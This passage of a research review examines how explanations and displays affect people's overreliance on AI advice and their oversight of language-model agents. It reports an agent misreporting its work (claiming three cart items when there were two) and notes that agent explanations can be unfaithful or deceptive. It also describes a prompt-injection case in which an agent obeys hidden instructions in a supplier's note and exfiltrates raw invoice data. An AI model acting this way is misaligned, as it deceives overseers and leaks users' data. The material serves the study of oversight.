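Reasons seem most likely to reduce wrong acceptances when they show the faulty part of the agent's working and people have something to compare it with. This would explain the results of the first convoy experiment and the traffic maps, but not those of Tatasciore's experiment, where students could see which conditions the recommender had missed and still caught no more of its bad advice.

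There is even less evidence about people who have other work to do. Outside the convoy programme, none of the experiments that measured decisions gave people a separate task to do while checking. The squad-robot experiment did include a separate task, but it didn't measure decisions. The claim that a reason makes busy people less complacent therefore depends mainly on 40 of the 60 people in the first convoy experiment, 20 who saw a reason and 20 who saw none. The effect was large, but no other laboratory has reproduced it under the same conditions.

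## When a reason is checked and when it is simply believed

Checking a reason takes effort, and people may skip it when the effort seems worse than an occasional mistake. That would explain why reasons lead people to accept wrong advice less often in some experiments but not in others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and tested it on 731 people who solved mazes with an AI's help.

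### The cost of checking

Someone who gets a suggestion from an AI can accept it without checking it, do the task alone, or use the AI's explanation to check it. Accepting it takes no effort but risks an error. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh effort against risk, often without noticing, and choose the option that seems most worthwhile. They borrow this idea from behavioural economics, where it describes how people ration mental effort. If they are right, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

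Suppose an AI picks the exit from a maze and is right 80% of the time, and a person would spend up to 100 seconds of effort to avoid a wrong answer. Accepting the AI's answer without checking it is then equivalent to losing 0.2 × 100 = 20 seconds on average. Solving the maze without the AI takes the person 10 seconds if it is easy and 60 if it is hard.

The AI also draws its path on the maze, and the person can see in 5 seconds whether the path is valid. The path is invalid one time in five, and the person then has to solve the maze. A hard maze takes 60 seconds to solve, so checking the AI's path, and solving the maze when necessary, takes 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds on average.

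| Situation | Accept unread | Solve alone | Check the explanation | Best choice without an explanation | Best choice with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, 5-second check | 20 | 10 | 7 | Solve alone | Check |
| Hard maze, 5-second check | 20 | 60 | 17 | Accept unread | Check |
| Hard maze, 30-second check | 20 | 60 | 42 | Accept unread | Accept unread |
| Hard maze, 30-second check, an error costs 250 | 50 | 60 | 42 | Accept unread | Check |

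On the easy maze, the explanation saves a few seconds but prevents no errors, because people would have solved the maze themselves. On the hard maze, it gives people who would otherwise have accepted every answer a reason to check. If the explanation takes 30 seconds to follow, they are better off accepting the answers without checking, unless errors have more serious consequences.

Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less time than doing the task and less time than people would lose, on average, to the errors they would otherwise let through. The second condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI were right 98% of the time and each error lost people 100 seconds, accepting its answers unread would lose them only 2 seconds on average, so even a 5-second check would waste time.

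### What happened in the mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI was right about 80% of the time. In the first study, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half saw only the exit the AI chose, while the others also saw its path. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the drawn path would reduce over-reliance in the medium and largest mazes but not in the smallest. It reduced over-reliance only in the largest.

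The second study replaced the drawn path with written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers with the written directions than with the drawn path, and about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In a final study, people gave up more pay to get a drawn path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and more for a drawn path than for written directions. This shows that they valued the explanations that were easiest to use, though they may have been paying more to finish sooner than to catch errors.

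These results fit the account well. The main weakness is that Vasconcelos and colleagues inferred effort from the size of the maze and the form of the explanation, without measuring how much effort people spent on checking. They suggest that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough, and that earlier experiments found no benefit because the tasks were too easy or the explanations too complicated. Both suggestions are plausible, but almost any result could be explained this way. A stricter test would time people on the task and on the check beforehand, then predict which answers each person would accept.

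The explanations were also unusual because every wrong answer came with a flaw that anyone who looked carefully enough would find. An agent with outdated information can support a wrong answer with a reason that has no visible flaw.

Discomfort, as well as effort, can keep people from looking at an explanation. *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which people acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of who would default. They avoided the AI's reasons when those reasons would have made them morally uncomfortable, so making the reasons shorter or clearer would hardly have helped.

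### When people are unsure of the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) got what looks like the opposite result in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. In their experiment, explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

In one study, 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced that answer. The AI was right 74% of the time, and each participant saw five biographies it had misclassified.

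The researchers measured decision difficulty, or how hard it is to choose between plausible answers, by how much people disagreed when they had no help from the AI. A biography would score 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if people split evenly among all five. The biographies that the AI got wrong scored from 0.1, where about 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

People accepted more of the AI's mistakes as the decisions got harder. On the easiest biographies, those who saw the highlights accepted fewer mistakes than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and was gone or slightly reversed on the hardest biographies.

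The evidence for this change is fairly thin. The change is significant when the researchers count how often people agreed with wrong suggestions (p = .039), but not when they count how often people chose the right profession (p = .118). Some people would have chosen the AI's wrong answer on their own. When the researchers allowed for this and split the biographies into easy, medium and hard, the highlights made no significant difference in any group.

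Still, this result needn't conflict with the maze result, because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one definite solution, and the drawn path lets a person check the AI's answer quickly. An ambiguous biography is hard because the reader doesn't know what the right answer would look like, even though it takes no longer to read than a clear one. If the AI highlights "patients" and suggests "surgeon", the reader can see why, but "patients" fits a physician equally well.

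So an explanation has to make checking informative as well as quick. If following the drawn path exposed only half of the AI's errors, the total for checking a hard maze would be 5 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 21 seconds, slightly more than for accepting the AI's answer without checking. The reasons on Harbarth and colleagues' traffic maps had the same flaw, since "accident" was quick to read but didn't show where the accident was.

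Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations of an AI's inner workings are best suited to large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. For harder decisions, they suggest giving people information about the problem itself, such as the medical literature behind a diagnosis. They caution that they tested only one task and one style of explanation.

### Written rationales that persuade

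Besides being useless, an explanation can make people more confident in bad advice, especially when the explanation is well written and they can't easily check it.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 real submissions to an innovation challenge run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendations with a written rationale. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

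Evaluators given AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely than those without it to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when that decision was rejection. Adding rationales to the recommendations made evaluators comply more but did not improve their decisions.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 version of the paper, evaluators who saw the AI's advice agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Those who never saw the advice agreed with it 54% of the time. The rationales therefore can't have raised overall agreement by much. Their main effect was on rejections. Evaluators who read rationales for rejecting proposals were more likely to reject them, including many that a panel of four experts would have passed.

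The researchers' conclusions changed somewhat between the 2025 and 2026 versions. In the 2025 abstract, both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening. In the 2026 version, which Heather Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In both versions, the rationales added nothing useful. The benchmark also deserves some caution because it was based on four experts' opinions of young ideas, and nobody yet knew which ideas would succeed.

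That uncertainty probably explains much of the result. An evaluator can compare a rationale with the proposal, but can't look up whether the idea is good. Lane and colleagues found that people agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, and suggest that people treat coherence as a sign of quality. This finding is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because a rationale for rejecting a truly weak proposal may be easier to write persuasively.

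The 2026 paper goes further and concludes that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Overrides are recorded, but verification is harder to observe. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) provides some direct evidence by tracking people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. Yet they didn't accept significantly more advice, so looking at the plan less had no clear effect on their choices.

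Other experiments suggest that wording matters. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found, in an experiment with 529 participants, that explanations mentioning sustainability changed what people chose, but the effect depended on how the explanation presented the information, not just on whether it was included. According to ScienceToStartup (2026), Marusich and colleagues found that a language model's written explanations made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong, without making their decisions more accurate.

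This evidence is easy to overstate. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised the paper, dropped the word "persuasion", and reported that the differences among their four kinds of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). They now conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task.

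### Trust and shifted responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), tried to measure the helpful and harmful effects of explanations separately. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI.

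The AI was right only half the time, no better than chance, because the researchers had deliberately altered some of its data. They did not tell the participants this. On average, each participant abandoned one correct answer for a wrong suggestion and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following a right one, so changing their answers made them less accurate overall.

After the 12 cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which explanations make the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency affects how often people abandon correct answers by several routes.

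| Route from perceived transparency to abandoned correct answers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made fewer errors. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more errors. Together, these outweighed the benefit, so people who found the AI more transparent made more errors overall.

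The evidence falls well short of showing that explanations caused these errors, although this account could explain why studies disagree. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not the feelings of trust and responsibility. As with the convoy trust ratings, following the AI may have raised people's ratings of it. The explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), and multiplying this by the total in the table gives an effect on errors of about 0.03, which is close to zero. The simple correlation between getting an explanation and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

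The two harmful routes fit the cost-of-checking account, though the researchers don't describe them in those terms. Trust lowers a person's estimate of the chance of error. In the maze example, someone who believes the AI is wrong only 10% of the time will expect to lose 10 seconds by accepting its answer to a hard maze unchecked and 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 seconds by checking it, so they will accept it. Shifted responsibility makes an error seem less serious. Someone who feels that half the blame belongs to the AI may count an error as a loss of 50 seconds instead of 100, which again makes accepting the better choice. The same explanation can therefore make checking easier and still leave people less inclined to check.

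### Making people think before they accept

If people skip a check because accepting a system's advice is easy, one remedy is to make accepting it harder. Researchers call ways of doing this cognitive forcing functions. A system can make people wait for its advice, record their own answer before seeing it, or answer a question before accepting it.

In the maze example, suppose the system makes everyone wait 10 seconds before responding. Accepting a hard maze unread now takes 10 + 20 = 30 seconds. Checking takes 10 + 12 = 22 seconds, because the 5-second check fits inside the wait and adds no time. The wait won't help people who spend it looking at something else, as a busy operator probably would.

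Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such devices did reduce over-reliance. People also followed the AI's correct advice less often, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared several remedies with ordinary explanations. Their 108 participants answered 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered every question alone, then again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. With 18 people per group, the kinds of support were:

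- a written explanation
- a visual explanation
- the AI's confidence, beside an estimate of the person's own
- a request that people rate their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI about its suggestion
- a chart of how well the person and the AI had done so far

Everyone therefore answered before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not protect them very well from its mistakes. In 203 cases where the AI was wrong, people had first answered correctly, and they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of them (46%). When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers. Overall, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from about 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right about 78% of the time. The car-price experiment also had people answer first, and they too abandoned correct answers.

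Deciding first may still help, because neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, and such a group might have done worse. Deciding first may also help people feel that a decision is theirs. Nordqvist (2026), in *Starting an idea without AI changed employees' sense of ownership*, reports that employees of the clothing company H&M felt more ownership of their ideas if they had begun work on them before using AI. That feeling could counteract the shift in responsibility, but the experiment didn't test whether people caught errors.

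People who had to answer the AI's questions rated the support as less easy and useful than people who only read an explanation did (3.9 versus 5.4 out of 7, p = .009). They also reported less trust and comfort (p = .024). People who had to rate their own confidence and the AI's also rated the support lower on both measures.

Lower trust may be reasonable when an AI is wrong more than a fifth of the time. The complaint about difficulty is more serious, because people who find a safeguard annoying will click through it or turn it off. Neither the questions nor the confidence ratings significantly improved accuracy, but displaying the AI's confidence did. The paper contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations helped. With only 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The accuracy scores also combine cases where the AI's advice was right with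 cases where it was wrong, which could hide a drop in how often people accepted wrong advice.

MIT Media Lab researchers say that systems that ask questions can support people's reasoning better than systems that give answers. The kind of question may matter a great deal. People who are asked only to reflect have more work to do but aren't told where to look. They can't answer a specific question, such as "Which road is the accident on?", without doing the check, and answering takes only a few seconds. None of these experiments compared general questions with specific ones.

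Other proposals are meant to weaken the persuasion directly. One suggestion from the innovation experiment, according to Okoone, is to show reasons both for and against a proposal and openly invite people to disagree. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding people that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify changing their minds. These ideas for future designs are sensible, but the researchers haven't tested them.

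### Checking the fog against the messages

The idea that people check more when checking takes less effort plausibly explains why RoboLeader's reason reduced wrong acceptances in the first convoy experiment. The reason named a hazard, such as fog, so operators knew which of the commander's messages to recall.

Several other features of the task favoured checking. It took little effort, and the commander's message usually settled whether a detour was needed. An operator who found a detour unnecessary could refuse it and keep the convoy on the original road, without having to work out a new route. In the mazes, by contrast, people who caught an error still had to find the exit. And because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, checking was worthwhile whenever a mistake would be more than three times as bad as the effort of checking.

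The simulation paused while operators decided, so checking took little time and mostly required them to remember. A reason could make this easier by reminding operators of a message they had read, but it couldn't help those who had missed the message.

The account also fits the second experiment, where the map already showed the hazards and the reason made little difference. But it doesn't easily explain why adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit in the first experiment. Perhaps the age made RoboLeader look better informed, so operators thought it less likely to be wrong, but adding explanations like this after the fact makes the account hard to refute.

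The convoy experiment did not test this interpretation. Wright and colleagues did not vary how hard the reasons were to check or how serious the consequences of a mistake were for the operator. The reason might have worked in another way, such as by making people feel more involved in the decision, as the researchers proposed.

Wright's existing data could provide a first test of whether reasons work by helping people recall the right message or by keeping them involved. If reasons aid recall, they should help most at junctions where the commander's message came long before the proposal, and least where it had just arrived. If they keep people involved, the delay shouldn't matter much. A new experiment could vary the effort of checking directly by showing some operators the commander's latest message about the stated hazard beside the proposal. Those operators should catch more bad detours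 than people who got the reason alone, and operators who had to open a separate log to find the message should catch fewer.

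## Reviewing the work of AI agents built on language models

People who supervise an AI agent built on a language model usually have much more to check than the convoy operator, who could judge a detour by recalling one message from the commander. They give the agent a goal, and it plans and carries out the steps itself, for example by browsing websites, editing files or running code. The agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result, and a mistake in any of them can spoil it.

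The agent's explanation can also take the form of a plan, a final summary or a running log. A plan shows what the agent intends to do, but not whether it did it properly. A final summary is short and can leave out the step that went wrong. A running log covers every action but may be too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart.

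Many systems in use work for shorter stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. How well people evaluate it therefore matters a great deal.

### Finding errors in an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Its display contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

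In the first study, participants had an agent run three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online cart, listing every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Even with a person supervising, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

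The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could still open the full log.

| Display | Contents | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Diagram of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 391 |
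| Citation | Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | Checklist of the task's requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 |

The specification did best, but people using it spent over two minutes longer on each answer. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks might explain some of the difference. The participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

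For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist directly to the log and tested this display on 12 new people. Each person judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The counts of wrong and right answers in the table are worked out from the published percentages and averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
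| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average seconds to catch a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with or without it, and accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two more right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

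The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so low confidence was a useful sign of error. With the new display, that difference disappeared. One likely reason is that the checklist was based on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a green tick.

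Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in detection. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Approving one step of a longer job

A display can improve detection more if it shows the person the evidence against a request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a task much like the convoy task, in which people approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions.

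In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Twenty people used each of four screens.

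| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Right requests approved | Median seconds | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 | 31.6 |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 | 44.3 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 | 43.0 |

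In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It didn't show that this would break the rules, so the person had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

People wrongly approved requests less than half as often with the fullest screen as with the plainest. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 and the criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2, so people judged the requests better and were also more willing to refuse them. RoboLeader's reason changed both measures in the same direction in the first convoy experiment, with a somewhat larger gain in sensitivity.

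Most of this improvement came from showing people the facts at all. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further. The estimated gain after statistical adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either arrangement. Reading the evidence roughly doubled the time per decision and raised the workload score from 27 to 43. These volunteers had no other task to do at the same time.

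### Checks that can't find the fault

People can also check an agent's work extensively and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functions.

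Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases this checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Charging a customer and refunding the same amount would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have looked just as diligent but missed the defect.

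In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it. Of the people who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This complicates the idea of complacency as too little checking, because most of these participants would have been rated as careful by the number of checks they made. They spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes), but fixing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't show that slower review would have caught more.

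Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that alertness fades quickly. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result is fragile, but it fits the suspicion that RoboLeader's frequent errors kept convoy operators alert.

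### What checking required in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh watched a computational biology team test whether coding agents could do ordinary laboratory work in a scientifically acceptable way. They describe three kinds of oversight: auditing after the agent finishes, monitoring while it works, and steering before it starts. Each depended on knowledge that the agent's output didn't supply.

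One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass, but when the team audited the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across flies. The chosen fly happened to be typical, but the agent's method could fail badly on the next set of flies, and a reviewer who looked only at the answer would have approved it. To catch the error, the team had to reconstruct the agent's procedure and know the correct one.

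Ryo, the lead researcher, monitored the work with a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't follow this pattern, something has already gone wrong. The check is quick and needs no explanation from the agent, but it can miss errors. For example, some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. If an agent confuses them, every label moves by one video frame, and the plot still looks fine. The team also wasn't watching agents continuously, so the example shows more about what to look for when monitoring than about how well people can keep it up.

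Steering the agent was a separate problem, because a short prompt left it to choose a method, which might be a bad one, while a long prompt required the scientists to anticipate and write down the details. One of them worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into the long instructions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one.

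This is fieldwork with one expert team, so it can't show how often such failures happen, but it suggests that many users would struggle to do the same checks. The convoy operator could compare RoboLeader's advice with the commander's messages, whereas these scientists had to rely on their own training to judge the agent's work.

### When approval becomes routine

Many agents ask permission before they act, which puts the user in much the same position as the convoy operator. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show complacency, because most requests are probably safe.

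A better test is whether people refuse a request that is clearly dangerous. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was for a dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Convoy operators who got no reason for the detours refused 46% of the bad ones, but a third of RoboLeader's proposals were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous request.

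These figures may be biased. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so the late group may include more people who click through quickly. Still, these biases would have to be very large for 13.6% to reflect good monitoring.

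People may keep approving an agent's requests because they are tired or in a hurry, even if they trust it no more than before. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. Some prompts also give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. In another 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

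In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether fewer prompts would help 113 people who weren't programmers supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

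The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Setting rules may have made them feel that the dangerous cases were already dealt with, though the experiment doesn't test that. Reducing the number of prompts didn't make people examine the remaining ones more carefully.

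Users seem to treat plans differently. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents. Many of these rejections may reflect a change of mind, but people are at least engaging with the content. The danger comes afterwards, if they assume that the agent will follow the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. This observation comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, which also notes that little research examines oversight in real work. An agent can skip a step it was supposed to perform, as the laboratory's agent did when it didn't average the data for each fly.

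Approving fewer of an agent's actions individually isn't always a sign of complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder calls the increase small. Skipping routine approvals and stepping in when something looks odd could be a sensible use of limited attention, but it works only if the mistakes look odd, and the hidden defects in the programming study didn't look odd.

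### The load of supervising several agents

Because agents can work unattended for a long time, people often run several at once. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to.

The times from Hossain and colleagues' experiment show roughly how long careful approval would take. Suppose a person supervises four agents and each asks for permission once every two minutes. Reading the full log for every request would take about 4 × 38.6 = 154 seconds, but the person has only 120. Reading only the short descriptions would take 65 seconds, a little over half the person's time. The person therefore has to skip some of the checking and, according to the attentional account of complacency, will skip whatever seems to run well by itself.

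In January 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of fatigue linked to using AI. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) presented the findings in *Harvard Business Review* on 5 March, and several news outlets covered them that month. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported that people who use several AI tools or oversee several agents were most at risk.

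The survey is weak evidence that supervising agents causes fatigue. Entrepreneur's *Do You Have 'Brain Fry'?* reports that the survey defined brain fry as exhaustion caused by using or supervising AI more than a person's mind can cope with, so anyone who answered yes was already blaming AI. People who run several agents may also have more demanding jobs to begin with. Bedard herself called the findings an early warning in an interview quoted by Search Engine Journal. Bedard and colleagues link brain fry to more errors at work, but a survey can't show whether tired supervisors miss more of an agent's mistakes. An experiment could test this by varying the number of agents and counting the errors people catch.

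### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The researchers scripted each of RoboLeader's recommendations together with its reason, so when RoboLeader gave "Dense Fog ahead" as the reason for a detour, fog was the basis for it. The report of fog might be out of date, but the operator never had to wonder whether RoboLeader had some other basis for its proposal.

A language model generates its explanation as text, which is not guaranteed to match what produced the action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 that found models' explanations can be unfaithful in this way. Passi and Singh, reviewing more recent work, warn that these explanations can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and they advise against relying on an agent's own account for an audit.

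Even a plain record of events can be false if the agent writes it. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

The reason an agent gives may not be the real one, and how much this matters depends on what the user does with it. If an agent wants to delete a file because it is a duplicate, the user can compare the two files. If they match, deleting one is probably fine, whatever led the agent to propose it. But a user who reads a sensible reason and concludes that the agent can handle the next hundred files alone is relying on that reason being the real one. An agent that has followed hidden instructions in a supplier's note may also give an ordinary reason for sending a file.

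Hossain and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their evidence from a separate recorder that logs what the agent does. Their good results therefore support showing people an independent record, but they don't show that an agent's own explanation would work as well.

### What carries over from the convoy

People refuse more bad proposals when the display directs them to something they can check, and this is the finding that transfers best to agents built on language models. Hossain and colleagues found an effect of broadly similar size with a different kind of agent and different participants. Extending the finding to any fluent account of the agent's reasoning would be a mistake, since people often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

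The warning about ratings also seems to apply here. Convoy operators' ratings of their trust in RoboLeader were a poor guide to how well they monitored it. People reviewing language-model agents rated their confidence in their own judgment, which isn't quite the same as trust, but those ratings were misleading too.

The size of the convoy effect may not hold for agents that rarely fail, because bad proposals were common both in the convoy and in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. When Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, most let it through. That study didn't compare prompts with and without reasons, so it doesn't show whether a reason would still help once people expect every request to be safe.

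None of these studies compared agents that gave reasons with agents that did not while people were busy with other work. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once, but they all had the same display.

No one has tested how showing the age of information affects people who review the work of these agents. The question applies to them because an agent may act on a web page it read an hour ago or a file that a colleague has since changed. A timestamp might prompt the user to look again, or it might make the agent seem well informed, as the age of RoboLeader's reports may have done. Unlike the convoy's operators, a user could often check whether the information is current by having the agent reload the page.
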